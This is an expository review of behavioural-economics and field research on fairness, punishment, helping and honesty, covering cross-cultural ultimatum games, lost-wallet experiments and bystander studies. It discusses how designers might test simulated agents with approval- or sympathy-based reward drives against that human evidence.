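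A designer can test whether chance alone can produce the mix of types by training agents with equal drives and upbringings, varying only the random numbers that guide their exploration. If both free riders and matchers appear, the human mix is not evidence that people differ in the strength of a drive. The designer can then retrain a free rider from a new random start. If its drive is too weak to make giving worthwhile, it should become a free rider again, whereas an agent that became one by luck may not. To test the effect of upbringing, the designer can raise copies of an agent among different partners.

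The human data don't show which of these explanations is right. Eichenseer and Moser's participants took about 13 minutes to complete both games, so their consistency could reflect a lasting disposition or just their mood at the time. The different mix of types in Russia might come from upbringing or from how the researchers recruited participants.

The mix of cooperator types can affect how well a group does. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier simulations in which each agent had a target ratio between its own reward and other agents' rewards. Groups whose members had different targets earned more in total than groups whose members all shared the same target.

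### Reputation-seeking agents in Clean Up

Those simulations used Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. Hughes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had both people and learning agents play it. They gave the agents a drive to keep up a good reputation:

reward = apples − α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has cleaned recently and c̄ is the group's average. Each agent's α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and its β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling behind the average was about 15 times the penalty for being equally far ahead.

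This is related to Approval Reward, but the agent loses reward for cleaning more than average, whereas generous people might expect extra approval. The formula also doesn't include what other agents feel. The designers give every agent information about who has been cleaning, so they have already decided what earns a good reputation.

The human players were recruited from University College London's psychology participant pool, 120 in all, and played in groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute rounds in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, with half the groups starting in each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and on-screen bars showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and each person saw only their own bar. Hughes and colleagues trained 120 agents for each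 condition, then tested them in groups of five.

Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable. They also more often took turns cleaning, and were less inclined to divide the river into territories. In both cases, groups that took turns more earned more.

The effect sizes did not match. The published test statistics can be converted into the share of variation that the condition accounts for, after removing stable differences between groups.

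| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of cleaning | 39% | 78% |
| Group earnings | 22% | 87% |
| Turn-taking | 9% | 71% |

Being identifiable affected the agents far more consistently than it affected people. This may be partly because the two versions of the game had different settings. For example, apples could grow back about twice as fast for people, and their rounds had twice as many steps. Hughes and colleagues adjusted the settings because people and agents react at different speeds, and checked that both versions still set individual gain against the good of the group. The different settings make it hard to compare amounts, so the agents' results match people's mainly in direction. The main results also compare whole groups, so they don't show whether the agents had the same mix of free riders and conditional cooperators as the students.

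The match in cleaning is weaker evidence for the drive than it appears. In the anonymous condition, the designers added heavy noise to the information the agent uses to calculate its reputation, so a drive that depends on that information was bound to work less well. The match in turn-taking is more surprising because nobody programmed the agents to take turns, but it may be due more to the game than to reputation. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories because apples soon stop growing when a cleaner leaves the river.

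They don't claim that reputation is the only possible explanation of the human results. They argue that anonymity would not affect most other drives used in Clean Up, including one that makes agents copy how helpful others are, because those drives don't depend on who is who. But the anonymous condition also removed the bars that showed people how much the others had cleaned, so a conditional cooperator with no interest in reputation would have had less to respond to and might have cleaned less as a result.

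A further experiment could separate these explanations by showing players how much the others have cleaned but not who did it. If cleaning stays high, conditional cooperation is probably enough to explain the human result. If it falls as far as it did in the anonymous condition, being recognised matters, as Approval Reward predicts.

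## Differences between societies in fairness and punishment

Most players in these bargaining and public goods experiments lived in industrial societies, and many were students. A drive fitted to their behaviour might describe bargaining in Zurich or London better than it describes people in general. When anthropologists took the same games to communities that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, they found much larger differences than researchers had seen between groups of students. A designer therefore has to decide whose behaviour an agent should reproduce.

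### Bargaining in 15 small-scale societies

In 1996, Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% of the sum on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered 48% under the same procedure. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes the fieldwork that anthropologists and economists organised to find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception.

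Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs in 15 societies. Each pair played once for a sum worth at least a day's local wage, and neither player knew who the other was. The table shows six of the societies.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Related everyday practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | Whaling crews divide each catch by strict rules |
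| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give their meat to the whole camp |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift creates a debt |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | Families share little with outsiders |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat, but often reluctantly |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families share little with outsiders |

The lowest average, 25%, came from the Quichua of Ecuador. Averages in industrial societies usually lie between 40% and 50%.

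Responders differed between societies at least as much as proposers did. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although almost half of their offers were for 30% or less. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers that gave them 20% or less. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above 50% about as often as offers below 50%, which the inequality-aversion model rules out.

Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. They might still have been selfish but afraid of refusal, so the team calculated which offer would have earned the most money given each society's actual refusals. Hadza proposers and the farmers among the Sangu of Tanzania offered roughly that amount. Most of the other groups for which the team could make the calculation offered more. But proposers did not know the refusal rates, and a very cautious proposer, who assumed that any offer that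 might be refused would be, would have offered about as much as those groups did.

Dictator games remove the fear of rejection, and the researchers ran them in three societies. On average, the Orma of Kenya gave 31%, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These averages resemble those of students, but few or none of the people in these societies gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

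### Games as familiar situations

When the Orma heard the rules of the public goods game, they called it the "harambee game", after the collections their villages hold to build a school or a road. They contributed 58% on average. Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee. This suggests that the players were following the custom of the harambee rather than a general tendency to be generous, though only 24 people played the public goods game.

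The other parallels are looser. Among the Au and Gnau, someone who accepts a large gift owes the giver a favour, which the giver may call in at an awkward time, so players who refused offers of 60% may have been avoiding a debt. Aché hunters often leave their prey outside the camp for others to find, while some Hadza hunters wait until dark to sneak meat home. These comparisons are plausible, but the researchers drew them after seeing the results, and most players they interviewed did not connect the game with anything in their lives.

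The team also ranked the societies by how much people gain from working with others outside the immediate family, and by a combined measure of market trade, settlement size and political complexity. Together, the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. A difference of one standard deviation on either ranking went with a difference of about half a standard deviation in the average offer.

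Age, sex, wealth, schooling and personal involvement in trade did not consistently predict what individuals offered. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people copy the standards of those around them, so trade can change a whole community, including members who never go to market. Noise may also hide individual differences. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites studies in which people's choices in economic games correlated with their later choices at about 0.6 after six weeks and only 0.36 after 124 days. Averaging over 30 people removes much of that noise.

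Differences between groups accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so a simulation that reproduces every society's average could still get most of the variation between people wrong.

### Markets, religion and community size

In a second round, the team tested 2,148 people from five of the original societies and ten new populations. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) report the results in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They replaced the market ranking with a measurement of the percentage of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Accra, the Ghanaian capital, and in a town in Missouri.

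They also added a *third-party punishment game*. The first player divides a sum with a second, who has no say. A third player, who starts with half that sum, can pay a fifth of their own money to punish the first player, who then loses three times the amount paid. The third player gains nothing by punishing. If the sum is $100 and the first player keeps $90, the third can pay $10 to leave the first with $60.

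The next table shows how offers varied, in percentage points of the sum. The estimates in the last two rows control for age, sex, income, wealth and several other variables.

| | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Third-party punishment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of average offers | 26% to 47% | 25% to 51% | 20% to 43% |
| Buying all food instead of none | +17 | +10 | +11 |
| Following Christianity or Islam instead of a local religion or none | +6 | +10 | +0.5 |

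The market result is stronger than the religion result. In the dictator game, the percentage of food that people bought accounted for 52% of the variation between the 15 population averages. The Au were again an exception, as they made fairly high offers although they buy almost no food. The religion result is tentative because 89% of the participants were Christian or Muslim, and the effect disappeared when the team controlled for differences between continents.

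Punishment depended more on community size. The team recorded the lowest offer that each person would neither refuse nor punish. With other variables held at their averages, the most common minimum was zero in a community of 50 people and half the sum in a community of 5,000. Henrich and colleagues think gossip is enough to keep people fair in a small community, where everyone hears about a stingy neighbour, but that news spreads less well in a large one, so people have to punish unfairness themselves.

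### Punishing generous contributors

People sometimes punish others who aren't selfish. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a ten-round public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to deduct three from any of them.

Students everywhere punished those who gave less than they did, to a fairly similar extent. But in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had given as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and his colleagues called *antisocial punishment*. This was rare in Boston and Nottingham. When punishment was allowed, contributions averaged 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law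 was weaker.

These were students of similar ages playing by the same rules, so the difference between industrial and small-scale societies cannot explain the results. Some of the punishment may have been revenge by free riders, who suspected the high contributors of punishing them. Other punishers may have disliked people who stood out. Henrich and colleagues, responding to earlier findings from Russia by the same three researchers, point out that punishment can sustain any custom, including an uncooperative one.

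Sympathy Reward gives an agent no reason to hurt a generous friend, but Approval Reward might, because a very generous player makes the others look stingy, and Byrnes expects the drive to produce some status-seeking. An engineer who installs Approval Reward should therefore check whether agents start to punish generosity in some simulated communities.

### When children begin to differ

If societies differ because children learn local standards, the youngest children should behave alike. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested this with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or other small treats, or reject it and leave both children with nothing. Some of these children were offered one treat when their partner got four, and others were offered four when their partner got one. Both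 groups also faced equal divisions, which showed how often they rejected treats for reasons other than inequality.

In all seven societies, children came to reject getting less than their partner. This happened by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Children rejected getting more than their partner only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and they started doing so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have influenced the children.

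The second result is weaker than it looks because only 437 children faced the favourable division, about 62 per society, with ages spanning up to 12 years. The study could easily have missed a moderate tendency in the other four societies. Blake and colleagues have made their data public, so a designer can check how firmly each society's results rule out such a tendency. The study also included no foragers or herders.

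As in the ultimatum game, Sympathy Reward alone would not lead anyone to refuse the smaller share, so an agent with only friendly drives would probably fail to match children in any society. The children may have refused because they felt the division was unfair or because they wanted to stop a rival from getting ahead.

Sharing follows a similar course. In a 2013 study of 326 children and 120 adults from six societies, Bailey House and colleagues found that when sharing left children with less for themselves, it became less common in every society as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as children moved towards the behaviour of local adults. When children could share without giving anything up, sharing rose with age in much the same way everywhere.

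House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) investigated why prosocial behaviour differs between societies in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. In eight societies, people's judgments of the right choice predicted how adults behaved. Children's tendency to follow new rules they were told about grew with age in similar ways across the societies, at about the time their sharing began to differ between societies. Punishment on behalf of others also begins in middle childhood and develops similarly, according to *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), which covers 603 children in six societies.

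Approval Reward could explain this combination if children everywhere find approval equally rewarding and gradually learn what earns it in their own society. An inborn tendency to copy other people would also explain it, even if approval were not rewarding.

### Objections to the field comparisons

The samples are small. In the first round, the Kazakhs and the Torguuds of Mongolia contributed only ten pairs each. Henrich and colleagues reply that they had 38 pairs per society on average, compared with 29 in a well-known study of students in four countries. This is a fair defence of the individual averages, but the evidence for a link with markets comes from only 15 societies. The correlation between bought food and dictator gifts in the second round was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.0.

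The explanations are also hard to separate. In the first round, the ranking for market trade correlated at 0.93 with the ranking for dealings between strangers and at 0.91 with political complexity. In a commentary on the 2005 article, Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban emphasized that the comparison cannot establish causes because nobody can assign people to cultures at random, and the team accepts this. Trade may make people fairer to strangers, or markets may spread most easily among people who already treat strangers fairly.

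Instructions differed too. The researcher working with the Aché compared the game to sharing meat, and the one in Ecuador gathered players by calling a *minga*, a communal work party. Richard Sosis argued that such differences in procedure could account for the results. The team's best reply is that large differences remained when the same researcher used the same procedure with different groups. Henrich found average offers of 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% in Los Angeles. In Ecuador, Quichua proposers offered 25% and their Achuar neighbours 43%, even though both were randomly paired with Quichua or Achuar responders.

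In the second round, every site used the same translated script, and players had to answer two test questions in a row correctly before playing. Henrich and colleagues also stopped players from discussing the game while they waited. In separate experiments, some of the researchers had seen young activists tell a whole village to split everything equally, and nearly everyone had obeyed. Ultimatum offers in the second round still ranged from 25% to 51%, and the societies the team revisited behaved much as before.

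Standard instructions cannot ensure that people everywhere understand a game the same way. The economist Ken Binmore argues that new players follow whichever custom the game reminds them of, and would adjust with practice. The team agrees that people must have understood the game differently in different places. But it rejects the related idea that people misunderstand anonymous games because they evolved to treat every encounter as one that might affect their reputation. If that were the whole explanation, people in the smallest communities, where everyone meets again, should be the readiest to refuse a low offer, but many of them refused almost no offers.

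Some researchers now adapt the game instead of standardising it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes a dictator game for BaYaka foragers in the Congo Basin, who usually consume food soon after they get it. Players divide sweets instead of tokens to exchange later, once with a recipient from their own ethnic group and once with a recipient from another. Adapting the game this way probably makes the choice clearer to the players but harder to compare with choices made elsewhere. A designer who turns the game into a task for an agent faces the same trade-off.

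### Four possible targets

The simplest target is one population, such as students in one city. The designer can give the agent a similar upbringing and compare whole distributions instead of averages. This suits someone who wants to model that population. But if the agent's upbringing leaves out a local custom, the designer may mistakenly build that custom into the drive.

A pooled average is worse because it hides differences between societies. The average offer across the 15 societies in the first round is about 39%, almost the same as the 40% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found in mostly industrial samples, even though the two groups of people are very different. An agent that offers 39% everywhere would match both averages without resembling either group.

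The full range of average offers, 25% to 57%, is too easy to match. Even a selfish proposer facing Fehr and Schmidt's mix of responders would offer a third, which falls within it. The range is still useful for rejecting an agent that offers 5% or 90%.

The most demanding target is how behaviour varies with environment. The designer tests how much an agent's offers change when its community changes, rather than whether it offers 40%. In the second round, dictator gifts were 17 percentage points higher in communities that buy all their food than in communities that buy none, with an interval of roughly 10 to 24. Ultimatum offers were about 10 points higher, with an interval of roughly 3 to 17. Matching both differences with the same drive is much harder than matching one average.

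### One drive in several simulated communities

To run this test, the designer puts agents with identical drives into communities with different rules. Depending on the community, agents get none, a quarter, half or all of their food by trading with strangers, and produce the rest themselves. In some communities everyone hears when an agent treats another badly, and in others only the victim knows. Combining every level of trade with each reputation rule separates the effects of trade and reputation, which tend to go together in real societies. After growing up, the agents play one-off games with strangers from their own community. With 15 or more communities and about 30 pairs in each, chance affects the simulated results about as much as the human ones.

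Suppose that an agent with Approval Reward has learned that people in its community approve of a share e for the other player. In the dictator game, it gives the share s, up to e, that maximises

(1 − s) − q(e − s)²

where q is how much it minds falling short, even if the disapproval is only imagined. The best gift is s = e − 1/(2q). If q is 10, the agent gives 5 points less than the approved share. With an approved share of one-third where nobody trades and one-half where everyone does, it gives 28% and 45%, which reproduces the human difference of 17 points. If q is 5, the gifts fall to 23% and 40%, but the difference remains 17 points. The difference therefore depends on what the agents have learned and says almost nothing about how strong the drive is.

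Sympathy Reward can also produce the same averages if agents give half to any stranger who registers as a friend and nothing to anyone else, and if trade makes strangers register as friends more often.

| Agent | Average gift without trade | Average gift with full trade | Agents giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval Reward, with a learned standard | 28% | 45% | None |
| Sympathy Reward, if trade turns strangers into friends | 28% | 45% | 44% without trade, 10% with |
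| Sympathy Reward, if everyone is always a friend | 50% | 50% | None |
| Null agent that understands the game | 0% | 0% | All |

The first two agents have the same averages but very different distributions. Among the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane, few or no dictators gave nothing, which fits the first agent better. A friend-or-enemy setting with many degrees could produce intermediate gifts, so these results count against a simple switch more than against Sympathy Reward in general. The third agent follows Byrnes's suggestion of fixing the setting at "friend". It fails as a model of people because its gifts never change, though an engineer might prefer it for that reason.

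The test fails if offers don't change as trade increases, or if they fall because agents learn to drive hard bargains. It also fails if offers change correctly but punishment doesn't. A designer who sets the drive's strength using dictator gifts can hold out the punishment data to test whether agents refuse low offers more often in communities where news of bad behaviour doesn't spread. Any of these failures might come from unrealistic trading rules instead of the drive, so it is worth trying more than one kind of market before rejecting a specification.

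If the designer tells agents that half is the approved share in trading communities, offers will rise with trade automatically, so the result will not be evidence for the simulated drives. The agents have to arrive at that standard through their own dealings. Null agents also need to grow up in every community, since they may bring habits from trading into the games.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that culture alone causes the differences between societies. The designer can test this with agents that have no social drive but copy the choices of their most successful neighbours. If their offers change with trade as much as those of agents with Approval Reward, the human differences between societies are not evidence for the drive. People could then have the same drives everywhere, and almost any drive that lets an agent adopt local customs would fit the human data. Children in all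 seven societies that Blake's team studied started refusing the smaller share, and in that case their behaviour is a better guide to the drive than the differences between adults.

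## Helping and honesty outside the laboratory

In nearly all of these games, the players know that someone is studying them. People who divide tokens fairly in front of a researcher may behave differently when they find a lost wallet. How they treat the wallet matters more to an engineer, because an artificial agent would spend little of its time in laboratory games.

### Reasons to expect a gap

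The economists Levitt and List argued in 2007 that games may give a misleading picture of everyday generosity. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, set out the economists' six reasons. Experimenters watch what players do, and players can rarely be sure of staying anonymous. Experimenters cannot fully control the context, which affects behaviour. The stakes and the people differ from those in real life. Players also choose from a short list of options over a short period. In List's own dictator games, for example, giving collapsed once players could also take money.

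Colin Camerer replied that most experimental economists don't consider resemblance to the outside world especially important. Armin Falk and James Heckman added that more laboratory experiments can test most of the objections, for example by raising the stakes. These replies are reasonable for someone testing a general theory of choice, but they don't help an engineer who needs to know how an agent will treat strangers, which requires comparing behaviour inside and outside the laboratory.

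### The same people in games and outside

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people in London, who came to the laboratory on three days in one week. On the second day they played seven games: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game. On the third day they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, an assistant asked each of them for one kind of help. Of those asked to help carry boxes, 88% did, and 70% of those asked to lend their phone did. Donation rates were 58% for a children's charity, 33% for an environmental charity and 50% for the laboratory's own research.

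The researchers calculated 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside the laboratory. Only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. But each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and with 50 people a correlation must exceed about 0.28 to be significant. Pooling the five situations gives a more precise estimate of the correlation between dictator gifts and helping, about 0.01 with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.13, so any general link is weak.

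Scores in the games correlated much more strongly with one another. For example, dictator gifts correlated at 0.50 with the amount players returned in one of the trust games. This fits the pattern Campbell and Fiske described, in which scores depend heavily on the method of measurement.

Other studies have found some agreement between behavior inside and outside the laboratory. Benz and Meier found that students in Zurich were more generous in the laboratory than in real donations, but the two were correlated. In Ethiopia, groups with more conditional cooperators looked after their forests better. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that researchers publish such successes more readily than failures. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that the published version of Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's paper, from 2019, includes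 a meta-analysis with an average correlation of 0.14. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation between people.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the prediction by making the dictator game more like a real request for money. Students played one or two of four versions. Days later, a woman with a collection bucket asked them on campus for a donation, and some weeks later they received an email about volunteering.

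| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donation on campus | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Share €5 with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Share €5 earned by typing with a charity | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Give some of the earned money to a collector at the door | 0.65 | 0.03 |

By the last version, the game was almost the same as the situation it predicted, and the collector even used the same words. The high correlation may therefore reflect people's habit of giving to collectors, or of walking past them, more than their concern for others.

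Donations on campus and interest in volunteering correlated at only 0.02 among 366 students. If agents in a simulated population differ only in the strength of their Sympathy Reward, those who give the most in one situation will tend to give the most in every other. Real people are much less consistent, at least when researchers observe each behaviour once. Wang and Navarro-Martinez note that games predict a combined measure of many behaviours better than a single act, so a designer should compare agents and people over the same number of acts.

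### People who don't know they are in an experiment

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer ran a dictator game at a bus stop in Las Vegas without telling the players. A man who said he was late for his ride to the airport gave the person waiting there some casino chips. In one version he suggested sharing them with another man nearby, who also worked for the researchers. Nobody shared anything, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News. People who knew they were in an experiment shared much more often.

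In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Robert Kurzban says that, on this evidence, people give in dictator games only because they know they are in an experiment, though he warns against relying on one study of one population. A LessWrong commenter discussing the same question objected that laboratory recipients, like the dictators, have come to take part, while the man at the bus stop was just nearby. People don't usually share a windfall with whoever is standing next to them.

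Jan Stoop got a very different result when he delivered transparent envelopes containing cash to the wrong addresses in a Dutch city. About half of the recipients sent them on, and he found similar rates in laboratory versions with students and with city residents. The two results are compatible because the casino chips were a gift, whereas the cash belonged to someone else. An agent whose sympathy drive depends only on how much each person gains would miss this difference, so it also needs some understanding of ownership.

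### Lost wallets in 40 countries

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment on returning other people's property. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and other public offices in 355 cities. Each assistant told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list in the local language and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some wallets also held local money with the buying power of $13.45. The researchers counted the employees who emailed the owner within 100 days.

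Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 countries and not significantly lower in any. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried wallets containing $94.15. In those countries, employees reported 46% of wallets with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with $94.15.

Few people expected this result. Of 299 members of the public, 64% predicted that reporting would fall as the money increased, as did 49% of 279 academic economists. By Roberts and Pashler's standard, the result is a good test of a theory because a theory could easily have predicted the opposite.

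Cohn and colleagues tested several selfish explanations. The effect of money did not depend on whether other people were present, whether the building had security cameras, or how strict American state laws on lost property were. A sample of wallets that the team collected still contained over 98% of the money. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning more money.

The team also removed the key from some of the wallets with $13.45. The key was useful only to the owner, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one. This suggests they cared about the owner's loss. To explain the effect of money, the researchers proposed that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. Survey respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no clear difference.

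Sympathy Reward could explain the effect of the key, but so could Approval Reward. An employee who emails the owner can expect thanks, and probably warmer thanks for returning a key or a large sum. Asking people about rewards does not rule out a wish for gratitude. Dislike of feeling like a thief could also come from imagining other people's disapproval. A version in which the finder could return the wallet anonymously would help separate the two drives.

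### Wallets that nobody emailed about

Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, with China lowest and Switzerland highest, according to Scientific American. National wealth did not explain most of the variation. Many readers took the figures as a ranking of honesty.

Researchers from 14 Chinese universities thought an unsent email was a poor measure of dishonesty, because an employee might keep a wallet behind the counter until the owner came back for it. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), they repeated the experiment in China and also counted the wallets they could recover. NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* reports that, across 500 locations in ten cities, 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Employees had therefore kept at least half of the wallets safe without emailing anyone.

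China came last of the 40 countries on emails, yet its recovery rate is higher than Switzerland's email rate. This makes the original ranking unreliable as a measure of honesty. The countries can't be ranked by recovery rate instead, because nobody counted recoveries in the other 39, where recovery rates would presumably also be higher than email rates.

Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, who worked on the original study, accepted the Chinese team's main findings but disputed one explanation, which linked safekeeping to collectivism (broadly, putting the group before the individual). They traced that link to an error in the regression and found that it disappeared when they corrected the error.

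A designer who tuned an agent to match the 14% figure might make it care too little about owners, when it only needed a different custom for handling lost property. A simulation should therefore record what happens to each wallet as well as whether the agent sends a message.

### Bystanders in public conflicts

The choice of outcome matters just as much in bystander research. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording in which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% when they thought there was one other listener, and 31% when they thought there were four. Psychologists use the term *bystander effect* for this fall in each person's readiness to help.

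The victim cares about something else, which is whether anyone helps. If five people each help with probability 0.31, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84

If two people each have a 0.62 probability of helping and act independently, the probability that at least one helps is 0.86. The victim's chances of getting help are therefore about the same in all three cases, even though each bystander becomes much less likely to act.

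Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) used security camera footage to study real conflicts in *Would I Be Helped?*. According to Science Codex's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes*, the researchers examined 219 arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, and found that having more bystanders made it more likely that someone would step in. At least one person did so in about nine out of ten conflicts. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that calming touches counted as intervention and that some bystanders had probably been drinking. The footage cannot show why people stepped in, and some may have been protecting a friend.

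Agents with Sympathy Reward could easily get this pattern wrong. Suppose that the victim's relief is worth the same to every agent, whoever provides it, and that stepping in costs an agent a quarter of that value. Each agent would like somebody else to do it. If all of them help with the probability that makes helping and waiting equally attractive, the chance that nobody helps is

0.25^(n/(n − 1))

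where n is the number of bystanders. The chance that someone helps then falls from 94% with two bystanders to 82% with five, whereas in the footage it rose with the number of bystanders. Approval Reward might reverse the fall, because a larger crowd offers more approval. So might a lower cost, since it is safer to break up a fight with others nearby. A designer should let the risk depend on how many agents step in before concluding that the drive is wrong.

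### Everyday requests for help

Most helping is far less dramatic. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and Floyd (2023) analysed videos of relatives and friends in daily life in eight cultures on five continents. People asked for small, immediate favours, such as passing a utensil, every couple of minutes on average, and others agreed about seven times as often as they refused. The pattern was similar across cultures, unlike offers in anonymous games. People gave a reason 74% of the time when they refused, but usually helped without explaining why.

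These data suit a simulation in some ways, because the acts are simple and frequent, and an agent without language can respond to a pointing gesture. But the helper and the person asking will meet again within minutes, so even a null agent could learn to agree. A high rate of agreement is still a useful minimum standard, because an agent that gives money to strangers but ignores a housemate's request for the salt does not behave like a person.

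### What a simulated wallet experiment needs

Field data avoid the artificial setting of a game, but the researcher usually knows less about the people involved. Cohn and colleagues recorded whether other people or security cameras were present, but we know little about what each employee had learned about lost property, what rules the employer had, or whether the employee considered taking the money. A designer has to fill in these details, and some of them determine the result.

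Suppose that an agent finds a wallet containing an amount of money m and a key worth $20 to its owner. Contacting the owner takes effort worth $8. The agent's Sympathy Reward gives the owner's gains a weight of 0.3. Compared with leaving the wallet in a drawer, contacting the owner is worth

0.3 × (20 + m) − 8

and taking the money is worth m. In some agents, an aversion to stealing subtracts 1.2 × m from the value of taking it. The table shows what each agent does.

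| Agent | Key, no money | Key and $13 | Key and $94 | $13, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Leaves it | Takes the money | Takes the money | Takes the money |
| Sympathy Reward | Leaves it | Takes the money | Takes the money | Takes the money |
| Sympathy Reward, cannot take the money | Leaves it | Contacts owner | Contacts owner | Leaves it |
| Sympathy Reward and aversion to stealing | Leaves it | Contacts owner | Contacts owner | Leaves it |

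The last two agents behave identically, so a simulation that leaves out the option to steal could reproduce the human pattern without any aversion to stealing. Concern for the owner could also explain much of the human result if most employees never seriously considered taking the money, because a larger loss is a better reason to write an email. Cohn and colleagues assume instead that failing to return the wallet itself feels like stealing, which could increase reporting even without sympathy.

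The agent therefore needs the option to take the money, keep the wallet safe or contact the owner, and each choice needs a realistic downside. It also needs to learn what belongs to whom during its upbringing. If that upbringing includes punishment for theft, even a null agent may return wallets out of fear, so the designer should vary the chance of getting caught. Security cameras did not explain why people reported fuller wallets more often, so an agent that does this only when a camera is watching has probably learned to avoid punishment.

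The rise in reporting when wallets contain more money is the most useful target. A designer can match a national average by adjusting the effort of writing an email, but that adjustment will not make agents report more often as the amount of money grows. The data from the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland also allow a held-out test. The designer can tune a population of agents to the 46% reporting rate without money, the 61% rate with $13.45, and the drop of about 9 points when the key is missing. Without further adjustment, the agents should then report about 72% of the wallets containing $94.15.

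## Moral judgments and what people actually do

Most of the public expected people to keep the fuller wallets in Cohn's experiment, and they were wrong. People can be just as wrong about what they themselves would do. This matters to a designer because datasets of moral judgments are easy to collect and cover far more of the world than experiments on behaviour, but they record only what people think is right or think they would do. People sometimes behave worse than their answers suggest, and sometimes better.

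### The main judgment datasets

In a *trolley dilemma*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a person in front of it. People reliably approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the person. In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) consider this contrast more interesting than the answer to either version.

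Researchers usually give a few such stories to several hundred students or online volunteers, but they don't all ask the same question. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, asked 334 people both whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* (2026) describes a web survey of 1,300 Japanese speakers that also varied whether the respondent was personally involved in the story. A designer should match an agent's task to the exact question the study asked, because someone can think an act is acceptable and still be unwilling to do it.

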